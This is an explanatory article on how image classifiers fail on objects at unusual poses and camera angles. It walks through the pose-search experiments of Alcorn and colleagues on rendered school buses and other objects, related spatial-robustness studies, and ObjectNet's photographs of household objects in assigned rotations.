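# Adversarial object poses and camera viewpoints against image classifiers

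## Poses, viewpoints and image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "umbrella". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that learn from large collections of labelled photographs. One common collection is ImageNet, whose standard version holds about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. These networks do well on new photographs of the same sort, but their accuracy can fall steeply when the object sits at an unusual angle to the camera. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built procedures that search for such angles. For example, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Strike (with) a Pose* that a network which recognised a school bus from the front mislabelled the same bus when it was overturned.

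### What a classifier returns

For each image the network computes one raw score per class, so 1,000 scores in the ImageNet case. A formula named softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer, or top-1 label, is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose top-1 label is correct. Inception-v3, the Google network that Alcorn and colleagues used for most of their work, has a top-1 accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet.

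The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image contains. ImageNet's list of classes has no entry for "none of these", so even a picture of something outside the list gets a most probable class. The exponential in the softmax also magnifies modest differences in raw score, so a class that leads another by 5 comes out about 148 times as probable.

We have to measure whether a classifier is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 0.9. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 are correct. They found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an older five-layer design's was close to its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that once a network labels almost every training image correctly,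 training can still improve its score by raising its confidence.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer networks tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly, with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. On corrupted or deliberately difficult images, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy. Older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while newer ones ended up close to calibrated or slightly overconfident. Those test sets do not vary pose systematically, so the results only suggest what might happen with objects at odd angles.

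Even perfect calibration guarantees little about a particular picture, because it describes an average over many predictions. Among a thousand predictions made with 0.99 confidence, a perfectly calibrated classifier should get about ten wrong, but those ten can be any of the pictures. If the thousand pictures include ten overturned buses, the classifier could misclassify all ten and still be calibrated.

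### Six numbers for a pose

The pose of an object is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Three numbers give the position (sideways, up or down, and in depth). Three angles give the orientation. Yaw turns the object about the vertical axis, pitch tips its front up or down, and roll turns it about the line from front to back. Because a pose takes six numbers to describe, it is usually called a "6D pose".

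Inside a renderer, the software that turns a 3D model, a camera and lights into an image, an object is a mesh of small triangles. To change the pose, the renderer moves every corner point v of the mesh by one rule, which Alcorn and colleagues write as

$$v' = R_y R_p R_r\, v + T$$

The three R matrices are 3 × 3 rotation matrices, one each for yaw, pitch and roll, and T contains the three shifts. The matrix nearest to v acts first, so the object rolls, pitches, yaws and then moves.

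In this example, a toy school bus is 2 units long and 0.6 units wide and high. Its centre is at the origin and its front faces the camera. The x axis points to the right of the picture, y upwards and z towards the camera. We follow one top corner of the bus's front.

| Step | The bus | Corner (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | upright, front to the camera | (0.30, 0.30, 1.00) |
| Roll 180° | on its roof | (−0.30, −0.30, 1.00) |
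| Pitch 30° | front end dips | (−0.30, −0.76, 0.72) |
| Yaw 90° | front points to the right | (0.72, −0.76, 0.30) |
| Shift by (0.2, 0, −10) | ten units away, slightly to the right | (0.92, −0.76, −9.70) |

The last step is to project the corner onto a flat image. The camera is at the origin, with the angle of view that Alcorn and colleagues used, 8.213° to either side of the centre line. At a depth of 9.70, the picture extends 9.70 × tan 8.213° = 1.40 units from its centre to each edge. The corner lies 0.92/1.40, or 65%, of the way to the right edge and 54% of the way to the bottom. In an image of 299 by 299 pixels, it lands about 247 pixels from the left and 231 from the top. With the same shift but no rotation, it would have landed at 207 and 115. Because projection divides by depth, changing the depth also changes the bus's apparent size, so at twenty units it would look about half as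 large.

Alcorn and colleagues limited their search to positions that keep the object's centre in the frame. An object 10 units from the camera can shift by at most 1.44 units up, down or sideways. The limit applies only to the centre, so a bus close to the camera can extend beyond the frame.

The bus and camera end up in the same arrangement if the bus stays still and the camera moves the opposite way. For the bus in the table, that means a camera ten units off one side, almost level with the bus's centre, held upside down and tilted by 30°. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) describe a viewpoint this way, with a yaw, pitch, roll and three shifts applied to the camera. They limit all six so that people can still recognise the object.

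Turning an object and moving the camera around it can give the same geometry, but not necessarily the same image. Alcorn and colleagues fixed their main light pointing straight down, so it falls on the underside of an overturned bus but on the roof of an upright bus seen by an inverted camera. An inverted camera also turns the road and sky upside down, whereas an overturned bus lies on a road that is the right way up. Alcorn and colleagues avoided this complication by rendering every object against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. A real bus stands on its wheels and the road hides its underside, so a camera travelling round it reaches only some of the views that a model turning in empty space can show. Dong and colleagues built each object model from 100 images taken from the upper hemisphere, roughly where a photographer could stand.

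### Why pixel distance does not measure a change of pose

Until then, research on classifier errors had concentrated on pixel-perturbation adversarial examples, which are images whose pixel values have been altered slightly to make a model err. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the usual formal definition, in which the classifier labels the original image x correctly and the altered image x̂ differently, and the distance D(x, x̂) is at most a small threshold ε. Researchers mostly measure D as the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the images, or the largest change to any single value.

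In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a network's label for a photograph by changing each value in the image by .007, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. They attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Changing every input by ε in whichever direction increases the score raises it by ε × m × n. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so changes of .007 add up to about 1,877 times the average weight. Neural networks are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply. The wrong answers can also have high confidence. With larger changes of .25, one network misread 89.4% of handwritten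 digits at an average confidence of 97.6%.

A search for a pose that fools the classifier adjusts six numbers instead of 268,203 pixel values, and it cannot set any pixel independently of the rest. This makes the search far more constrained but also far easier to carry out thoroughly. Trying 31 values for each of the six pose numbers takes about 890 million renders, while trying just two values for each pixel entry would take a number of images with more than 80,000 digits.

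A small change of pose can change many of an image's pixels by a large amount. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel flips from one extreme to the other, but a person sees the same stripes. Photographs are less extreme, but wherever an edge moves, the pixels along it change. Sharif and colleagues measured two 32-by-32-pixel images, of a dog and a horse, that others had slightly rotated and shifted. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differed from the original, and at least one value had moved by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) made the comparison for all the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of this size, and reports that no scaled, rotated and shifted copy fell within the usual pixel-distance limits of its original.

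Two images can also be close in pixels but look different. When Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels in images of digits, choosing them to confuse people, participants in an online study named the digit correctly only 3% of the time. Closeness in pixels is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, so there is no particular reason to expect a defence against small pixel changes to help with small movements.

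Newer networks are still sensitive to small movements, even after training on very large datasets. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that shifting an image by a single pixel significantly changed its representation in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2 for about 40% of test images.

Unlike shifting a picture, rotating a solid object brings some surfaces into view and hides others. After a large rotation, the new image may not resemble the original even to a person, but the object and its correct label stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether such an image should count as an adversarial example if a classifier misclassifies it.

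### Averages, worst cases and the training distribution

A classifier's training distribution is the range of images its training examples came from and how often each kind occurs. ImageNet consists of photographs people chose to take, and people mostly photograph a bus upright, from the front or side, and in the middle of the frame. This usual, upright view is the object's canonical pose. An image is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The boundary is blurry, since overturned buses occasionally appear in news photographs.

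Alcorn and colleagues tried to check whether their poses were out-of-distribution. For each of a random selection of misclassified renders, they retrieved the five most similar photographs from the roughly 1,300 training images in the object's class, and found none that looked much like the render. They take this as evidence that the poses are out-of-distribution, but it is fairly weak evidence because they measured similarity with another classifier, AlexNet, whose internal features may also be unreliable for objects at strange angles.

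How badly a classifier does on unusual poses also depends on how failures are counted. The average-case failure rate is the share of errors over poses drawn at random from a stated range. A worst-case search looks within that range for the pose at which the classifier does worst, and even one error counts as a failure. If a classifier gets an object wrong at exactly one of 775 poses, its average-case failure rate for that object is 0.13%, but the object counts as a failure in a worst-case search that tries all 775.

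Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured both on the same range. They worked with flat photographs, which they rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to 24 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width in each direction. Their grid had 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, so 775 combinations per image. A standard ImageNet network had these accuracies:

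| Test | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 63.39% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 47.83% |
| Worst of all 775 combinations | 31.42% |

Trying ten random combinations of angle and shift already causes much of the drop in accuracy. A gradient-based search, which adjusts the angle and shift to increase the network's error, left accuracy at 63.12%, barely lower than a single random try. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error against angle and shift and found many small local peaks, where such a search gets stuck. Most images fooled the network at only a few settings, but a significant fraction did so at 20% or more of the settings tested.

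How meaningful an average is depends on the range of poses tested and how often each one appears. Alcorn and colleagues drew each angle evenly from the full circle, so a bus on its roof counts as much as a bus on its wheels, which does not match what drivers see on the road. Drawing the three angles separately also over-represents buses standing on their noses or tails. A worst-case figure does not depend on how often each pose occurs, but it also does not show how often the bad pose would occur, and the search behind it can miss a worse pose. Dong and colleagues point out that a fixed collection of test photographs cannot supply a worst-case figure, because the pose that defeats a given model may not be among the pictures.

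When a search finds a pose that the classifier gets wrong, the cause may be that the training data contain hardly any objects at that angle. Or the classifier may be fragile even around the angles it was trained on, so that a slight turn away from a familiar view is enough to cause an error. Alcorn and colleagues raise both possibilities, and both can be true at once. Experiments on poses and viewpoints have to determine how much each explains the failures, and so whether the failures belong with adversarial examples or with gaps in the training data.

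## The overturned school bus: searching rendered poses

Alcorn and colleagues, from Auburn University and Adobe, put their paper online in 2018 and presented it in June 2019 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. The picture on its first page shows a school bus that Inception-v3 labelled correctly from the front, with a confidence of 1.0. The network labelled two other renders of the same bus "garbage truck" at 0.99 and "punching bag" at 1.0, and it labelled a photograph of a real bus in an unusual pose "snowplow" at 0.92. It labelled a motor scooter "parachute" and "bobsled", both at 1.0.

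The group chose these pictures from millions of renders, so the pictures show that such errors exist, but not how common they are or whether the angle causes them.

### The search problem

To draw a picture, a renderer needs the object's mesh, the images that cover its surface (textures), a background, a camera and lights. Alcorn and colleagues hold all of these fixed and write them as φ. Only the six pose numbers, w, vary. For a wrong class t, picked in advance, such as "punching bag", the search looks for the pose

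$$w^* = \arg\max_w f_t(R(w;\phi))$$

R(w; φ) is the rendered image and f_t is the probability that the network gives to class t. In practice the search minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln f_t, which is smallest where f_t is largest. A target probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and 0.4 gives 0.92.

A targeted search like this one succeeds only if the network returns one particular wrong label. The group hardly needed an untargeted search, which accepts any wrong label, because the network misclassified most randomly chosen poses.

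### Thirty objects and a check on ordinary views

The group bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept 30, each matching an ImageNet class that a car might meet in traffic. Twenty are vehicles, and the other ten include a traffic light, a park bench, a German shepherd and an umbrella. The plain background had a second purpose. Classifiers can sometimes name an object from its surroundings alone, so a road under the bus would have made it harder to tell what the network recognised.

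Errors at unusual angles are informative only if the network recognises the same 3D model at ordinary angles. The group therefore rendered each object from 36 ordinary views, turning it on the spot in steps of 30° at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these renders correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.78. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs was lower, at 77.45%, but the comparison is biased towards the renders because recognition by Inception-v3 was one of the criteria for keeping a 3D model. The result still shows that computer graphics alone did not confuse the network.

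They also compared renders with photographs. For 17 additional 3D models, they found photographs of the exact real counterpart, such as a particular year's Mercedes. They erased the object from each photograph, filled the gap with matching background, and rendered the model in the same place and pose. The network gave the photograph and the render the same top label in 71.43% of the 56 pairs. The renders are therefore decent but imperfect substitutes for photographs.

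### Three ways of searching

Random search samples a new pose on each try and keeps the best one. It draws all six pose parameters uniformly from their ranges, with depth between −28 and 0, and doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose the next pose. Each try takes little time because the ordinary renderer is several orders of magnitude faster than the specialised one described below.

Early runs showed that depth strongly affected the network's predictions, so the group added a version of random search that narrows the depth range first. It renders ten random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced depths, 300 in all, and records the highest target probability at each depth. It then samples random poses between the two best depths. The best of the 300 poses also served as the starting point for the two gradient-based methods.

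These two methods work out how the loss changes as each pose number changes, and then move every number in the direction that lowers the loss. The list of slopes is the gradient. An ordinary renderer does not supply it, but finite differences can estimate it:

1. Raise one pose number by 0.0005, render the object and record the loss.
2. Lower the same number by 0.0005 from its original value, render again and record the loss.
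3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 0.001. If the losses are 2.3004 and 2.3000, the slope is 0.4.
4. Do the same for every other number, then move each one against its slope by 0.001 times the slope, here by 0.0004.
5. Repeat for 100 steps.

The group replaced each angle with its cosine and sine, so that 359° and 1° are treated as close together. Nine numbers then describe the pose instead of six, and each step takes 18 renders.

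The third method calculates the slopes instead of measuring them. Backpropagation traces a change in the loss back through every layer of a neural network to the input pixels. Tracing it further, to the pose, requires a renderer that permits the same calculation. Ordinary renderers do not, because of rasterisation, the step that decides which triangle each pixel shows. When a triangle moves slightly, a pixel near its edge keeps showing the same triangle until it abruptly switches to another, so there is no useful slope to follow. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) uses an approximate slope that treats the abrupt switch as a gradual one. The paper applied this method to reconstructing 3D shapes from single images, and Alcorn and colleagues later used it to search for poses.

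For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that random search had returned most often. Each method had 50 runs for each pair of object and target, or 75,000 runs in all.

| Search | Runs that reached the target label (median) | Highest target probability (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, depth settled first | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

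A run can reach the target with a probability of only 0.2 or 0.3, because among 1,000 classes that may be enough to lead.

The gap between 78% and 92% is hard to interpret. The methods ran for the same number of steps, but a finite-difference step needs 18 renders and a random try needs one, so the gradient search probably used many more images per run. On the other hand, the targets were labels that random search had already found often, which favours random search.

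### Why the differentiable renderer did badly

Alcorn and colleagues found the calculated slopes "surprisingly noisy" and tried two remedies. Splitting the movement into 50 successive rotations and one shift helped, and the 32% includes this change. Using six cameras at once, so that surfaces hidden from one could still influence the search through another, lowered the success rate from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat. They tested the six-camera method on only these two objects because it required so much computation.

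*Soft Rasterizer* (2019), which presents a competing renderer, identifies two specific limits in the renderer of Kato and colleagues. That renderer passes no gradient to triangles hidden behind others, and it cannot optimise the triangles' depth. Both limits would hurt a pose search, because turning a bus over brings hidden triangles into view and depth is one of the pose parameters to which Inception-v3 is most sensitive.

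The two renderers also produced different images. The group had to match the lighting by eye and cut the meshes into about 15 times as many triangles to get comparable quality, and they warn that the 32% is not directly comparable with the other two rates. But they also report that finite differences still worked better than the calculated slopes in preliminary runs with the differentiable renderer alone. They did not publish the data from those runs, but if the result holds, the slopes were the main problem.

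A gradient search over a few parameters can perform poorly even when the gradients are exact. Engstrom and colleagues could calculate exact gradients for their flat photographs, but the search still did little on ImageNet, as the previous section described. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than a single random rotation and shift, leaving accuracy at 62.69% compared with 60.93%. Taking the worst of ten random tries lowered accuracy to 20.13%, and searching the full grid lowered it to 2.80%.

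Local peaks trapped this search, but they are less of a problem when a search adjusts thousands of pixel values. Earlier work had found that the peaks in that case are about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the search climbs. When the group rotated and shifted handwritten digits, they found fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the slope gives no direction.

Different starting points probably explain why finite differences reached 92% despite this. Engstrom and colleagues started from one random setting. Alcorn and colleagues, who had also found many separate peaks and valleys in their loss, started from the best of 300 random poses, which was probably already close to a good solution. Random sampling alone reached the target in 78% of runs, so following the slopes seems to have helped only in the last part of the search.

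Two more results from flat photographs are relevant to solid objects. Rotating a photograph cuts off its corners, which could cause errors by itself. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a black border around each photograph, so that nothing left the frame, and the grid search still cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.60% to 15.38%. They also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small pixel changes. Its accuracy under the grid search was 6.02%, compared with 2.80% for the ordinary network, so resistance to pixel changes gave almost no protection against movement.

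### Three per cent of random poses

To find out how common the errors are, the group dropped the target labels and drew random poses, a million for each object under each of three lighting levels. In the terms of the previous section, this measures an average-case failure rate. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in 3.09% of the images, which is the origin of the paper's headline that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space. The objects varied widely:

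| Object | Random poses labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Umbrella | 49.88% |
| Street sign | 26.32% |
| Motor scooter | 20.49% |
| Cell phone | 14.97% |
| German shepherd | 9.61% |
| Fire engine | 4.31% |
| School bus | 3.48% |
| Minivan | 0.66% |
| Jeep | 0.29% |

The mean over all 30 objects is about 7%, more than twice the median, because a few objects scored much higher than the rest. Boxy vehicles scored lowest. Part of the reason may be that ImageNet has separate classes for minivans, minibuses, moving vans and police vans, so classifying a minivan as a minibus counts as an error.

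Lighting made a modest difference. For the median object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the two lighting levels furthest apart. The group correctly concludes that accuracy is low in any light, but 2.29 points is a large fraction of the 3.09% accuracy.

The network's wrong answers varied widely. Across all objects and poses, it returned 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Its errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 still covered 797 labels, with a median of 240 per object. However, these counts come from 3 million renders per object and include any label that appeared at least once.

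The network's median confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, so the "punching bag" at 1.0 is far from typical. A system that ignored answers with confidence below 0.5 would discard most of these errors but also, at least for a typical object, more than half of the correct answers. The network was still overconfident in the sense of the previous section, since a calibrated classifier that is right about 3% of the time would have an average confidence of about 0.03.

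### How much of this is the pose?

The 3.09% depends heavily on how the group sampled the poses. Most of these poses are much stranger than what a self-driving car might see as it speeds towards an accident, the comparison Kunz (2019) makes in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, an article on Adobe Research's website.

An object is roughly upright when its pitch and roll are both within 30° of zero, which happens in one sampled pose out of 36. Poses with both angles within 30° of 180° are equally common and also roughly upright, because the two half-turns together turn the object to face the other way. The two cases make up about one sampled pose in 18, or 5.6%.

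Distance also matters. The sampled depths probably put the object between 2 and 30 units from the camera, since those are the limits in the differentiable renderer's set-up, which the group matched closely to the main renderer's. Inception-v3 recognised 83.23% of the ordinary views, which were rendered from 4 to 8 units away. If the 2-to-30 range is right, about 79% of the random poses put the object farther away than any ordinary view did, and half put it beyond 16 units, where it looks less than half as wide as in the most distant ordinary view. At 30 units, the toy bus of the previous section would be about 69 pixels long from the side and 21 pixels wide from the front, in a 299-pixel image. At 2 units, its front would not fit in the frame.

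A network that recognised every roughly upright vehicle in the nearer half of this range, and nothing else, would score 2.8%, close to the measured median. The 97% therefore mostly reflects how much of the sampled space contains tipped, distant or cropped objects, and it would change with different limits. The group did find that correct answers clustered at particular angles and close to the camera, while confident errors were spread almost evenly over the range.

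Distance does not explain all the errors. The group ran the same random search on five balls, and Inception-v3 misclassified only 4%, 4% and 5% of the poses for three soccer balls, but 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball. Many of the wrong labels for the last two were reasonable, such as "golf ball". If small size were enough to cause errors, the network should have misclassified the soccer balls more often too. A ball has the same outline whichever way it turns, so the contrast suggests that rotation causes many of the errors on the other objects. This is not conclusive, because a soccer ball's pattern may be unusually easy to recognise, and the group leaves open whether the pattern or varied training photographs made the difference.

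The group also mapped the network's predictions for 15 four-wheeled vehicles in the centre of the frame, at a depth of −3 and a yaw of 45°, varying only pitch and roll. By the same reckoning, the vehicles were about 5 units away, within the range of distances in the ordinary views. The group reports that the network misclassified all 15 vehicles at 83% of the sampled poses, a figure that seems to come from this map.

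*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) reused the rendering pipeline to test 38 newer networks and separate the effects of rotation and distance. When each object stayed at a fixed distance and turned about one axis, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, depending on the network. When the objects turned about all three axes and were also shrunk, it fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. Rotation alone therefore causes substantial failures, and distance makes them worse. The best network still got 75% right in the hardest condition, so the 3.09% figure is a poor guide to the most capable networks of 2022, let alone later ones.

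Some poses may not have a right answer. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task", meaning that the image may not contain enough information to determine the label. Abbas and Deny give the example of a jeep seen from underneath, which could be almost any car. The jeep was the worst-classified object in the random search, and some of its errors probably come from ambiguous views like this.

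The random search counts every misclassification as a failure, including those a person would also make. The group did not measure how often people could name the objects in its renders. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) later gave people and networks the same test, using images other than these renders.

### Errors after small turns

The group also tested how far an object has to move before the network's prediction changes. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. They then tried 100 random new values for each of the six numbers, keeping the other five fixed. The figures below are medians over poses and objects.

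| Number changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused one |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical shift | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The smallest angles were converted from 0.18, 0.14 and 0.16 radians, so they are less precise than they look. Yaw caused fewer errors than pitch or roll, which is consistent with the views people usually photograph. The renderer applies yaw last, so an upright bus stays upright when its yaw changes and looks much as it would to someone walking around it.

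The experiment measured the 8° change in pitch from random poses that the network classified correctly, many of which may already have been close to failing. It did not test whether a bus seen from the front becomes unrecognisable if it tips by 8°. For pitch, 17% of the new values kept the correct label, which is about 61° of the full circle. If those 61° formed one unbroken stretch, a random starting point inside it would be about 15° from the nearest edge on average, and a bus in the middle could tip by 30°. The measured 8° is shorter than that average, which suggests that the network's correct answers come in shorter, separate ranges of pitch. This calculation is rough because the stretches must differ in length from one starting pose to the next.

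The test therefore shows that the network's correct answers are fragile. It does not establish that the network is fragile around the views most common in its training photographs, which is one of the two explanations the group wanted to tell apart.

### Do the same poses fool other networks?

Researchers call it transfer when an image that fools one network also fools another. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can prepare images on their own network and use them against someone else's. It may also be a sign that the networks fail for a common reason.

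For each object, the group took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. AlexNet, an older and weaker network, misclassified a median of 99.9% of these poses, and ResNet-50 misclassified a median of 99.4%.

For AlexNet, the 99.9% means very little. In a separate retraining experiment, Alcorn and colleagues found that the original AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same 30 objects. Poses selected because they fooled Inception-v3 therefore fooled AlexNet only about 0.2 percentage points more often than random poses did. The paper gives no such baseline for ResNet-50.

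How often the networks give the same wrong label is better evidence. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%. If wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, two networks would agree about 0.1% of the time. The real labels are far from evenly spread, so chance agreement would be higher, but 27.7% still suggests that the two networks respond to something in common. All three learned from the same photographs, which may be why. Even so, ResNet-50's wrong label differed from Inception-v3's in nearly three quarters of its errors.

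The comparison with YOLOv3 has a better control. YOLOv3 is an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. It learned from MS COCO, a different collection of photographs with 80 classes. Only 13 of the 30 objects both had a matching class and were easy for YOLOv3 to detect in ordinary views. For these 13, the group measured its accuracy on three sets of poses:

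| Poses shown to YOLOv3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary views, object turned about the vertical axis | 93.80% |
| Random poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly and confidently | 81.03% |
| Random poses that Inception-v3 misclassified | 24.50% |

The 75.5% transfer rate comes from the last row. YOLOv3 did well on the poses that Inception-v3 could handle, so the drop of 56.5 points shows that many of the same poses are difficult for both networks. But the poses that Inception-v3 gets right tend to be close to the camera and at certain angles, where any detector would do better. The drop is therefore what one would expect if some views were hard for networks in general, because the object is small, the angle is rare in photographs, or too little of the object is visible.

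The average also hides large differences between objects. YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in 4 of its 1,350 misclassified poses and the moving van in 15. It recognised the umbrella in 907, and the jeans in 943, where the group accepted "person" as the correct label. Confusion between similar kinds of van cannot explain the moving van's failures, because YOLOv3 only had to label it "truck".

### Photographs in ImageNet and online

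If the failures come from missing training examples, photographs like the misclassified renders should be rare in ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour search in the previous section found none among training images of the object's own class. Alcorn and colleagues also searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which cover all the classes, and the most similar photographs sometimes came from the class that Inception-v3 had wrongly predicted. By AlexNet's measure of similarity, those renders looked more like the wrong class than their own, so the errors may be less arbitrary than the list of 797 wrong labels makes them seem. However, the group describes its examples as cherry-picked and does not report how often this happened.

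The group also tested whether the failures were specific to computer graphics. They collected 150 photographs from the internet, five per object, all of which Inception-v3 misclassified. They then posed each 3D model to match its photograph and placed it on the same background, with the original object removed. When the photographs looked unlike typical ImageNet pictures, Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renders. When they looked typical, it classified about 45% of the renders correctly, even though it had misclassified the photographs.

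As with the AlexNet result, the 98.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because the median object is misclassified in about 97% of random poses. A render in a strange pose would probably have been misclassified whatever the photograph showed. The photographs of typical views are more informative. Inception-v3 misclassified about 55% of the renders matching them, compared with 17% of the ordinary views in the original check, so the renders reproduce some of what made the photographs difficult, perhaps including their backgrounds.

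The most direct evidence that the failures occur outside a renderer comes from videos of real objects. The group filmed a cell phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles and extracted the frames that Inception-v3 got wrong, although it recognised all four objects in their usual poses. Because the group kept only the misclassified frames, the results do not show how often a camera moving around a real object would capture such a view.

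## Objects photographed and rendered at chosen angles, without a search

To measure how often an odd angle causes an error, researchers have to choose the angles before they know how any model does on them. Several groups have done this, using photographs or renders. ImageNet-V, the test set of Dong and colleagues, instead uses viewpoints found by a search.

### Household objects in assigned poses

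For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an object they owned from a list of ten. A phone app then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from the top, at 45° or from the side) and one of 50 rotations. The app showed the rotation as a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from its usual position to the required one. The box then stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined the object up with it, holding or propping up the object if necessary. Workers aligned the objects to within about 20°.

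The rooms, camera angles and rotations make 600 combinations. A typical class has about 160 photographs, which cover at most about a quarter of those combinations.

The group received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and discarded about 48%. Many workers who did not have an object photographed a picture of it on a screen, and such images are very easy for models to classify. The checkers rejected a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules, so that the set would not lean towards images that people find easy. The final set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes and no training images. Its licence forbids tuning a model on the test photographs.

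ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. On these classes, six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's. The newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet photographs right, whereas seven people who named the objects in the scenes scored about 95% in a preliminary test.

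Barbu and colleagues tried to measure how much each condition contributed. For each class, they ranked the rooms, camera angles and rotations by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the ranked results over all classes. The gap between the best and worst settings was about 20 points for rotations and 15 each for rooms and camera angles.

These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. Ranking settings by their results produces a gap even when the setting makes no difference, because some do better by luck. A class with 164 photographs has about 55 per camera angle. At an accuracy of around 29%, a rough calculation suggests that luck would put the best of three camera angles 8 to 10 percentage points above the worst. For the four rooms, luck would produce a gap of 12 to 15 points, about the same as the gap the group measured. The ranking of rotations is even less reliable, because each class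 has only about three photographs per rotation. The group also reports that keeping only the best settings mostly restores the accuracy seen on ImageNet, but this comparison has the same problem.

The ObjectNet group then made a one-time exception to its own licence and retrained ResNet-152's last layer on some of the dataset's photographs. On the classes shared with ImageNet, accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, 8 images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. The group concludes that ObjectNet is difficult because of its varied conditions, not because of some quirk of its photographs.

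This only partly tests whether missing training data causes the failures, because the last layer can only reweight features that the rest of the network learned from ImageNet. If none of those features responds to a chair on its back, training the last layer on a few dozen photographs of such chairs will not create one.

### Cropping away the clutter

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that comparing accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet was unfair because ObjectNet's photographs, taken in homes, show other things besides the labelled object, while ImageNet's mostly show a single object. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs of the 113 classes the datasets share. Six networks scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher on the boxes than on the whole photographs. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

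The gain from cropping was only 10 to 15 points over the scores that Barbu and colleagues published. Borji's scores on whole photographs were lower than theirs, possibly because they processed the images differently, and their code was not available. Even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores, at least 15 points of the gap would remain. Borji (2021) reached the same conclusion in a longer analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification*. A revised version of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) used the same boxes with another family of networks and also found a "solid improvement".

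Cropping removes distracting objects and makes the labelled object larger but does not rotate it, so the accuracy it recovers has little to do with pose. The remaining drop in accuracy is an upper limit on the effect of pose, because other things also make these photographs difficult. Borji found hands covering objects, dim light, unusual specimens and a few wrong labels. Some of the photographs were hard even for a person.

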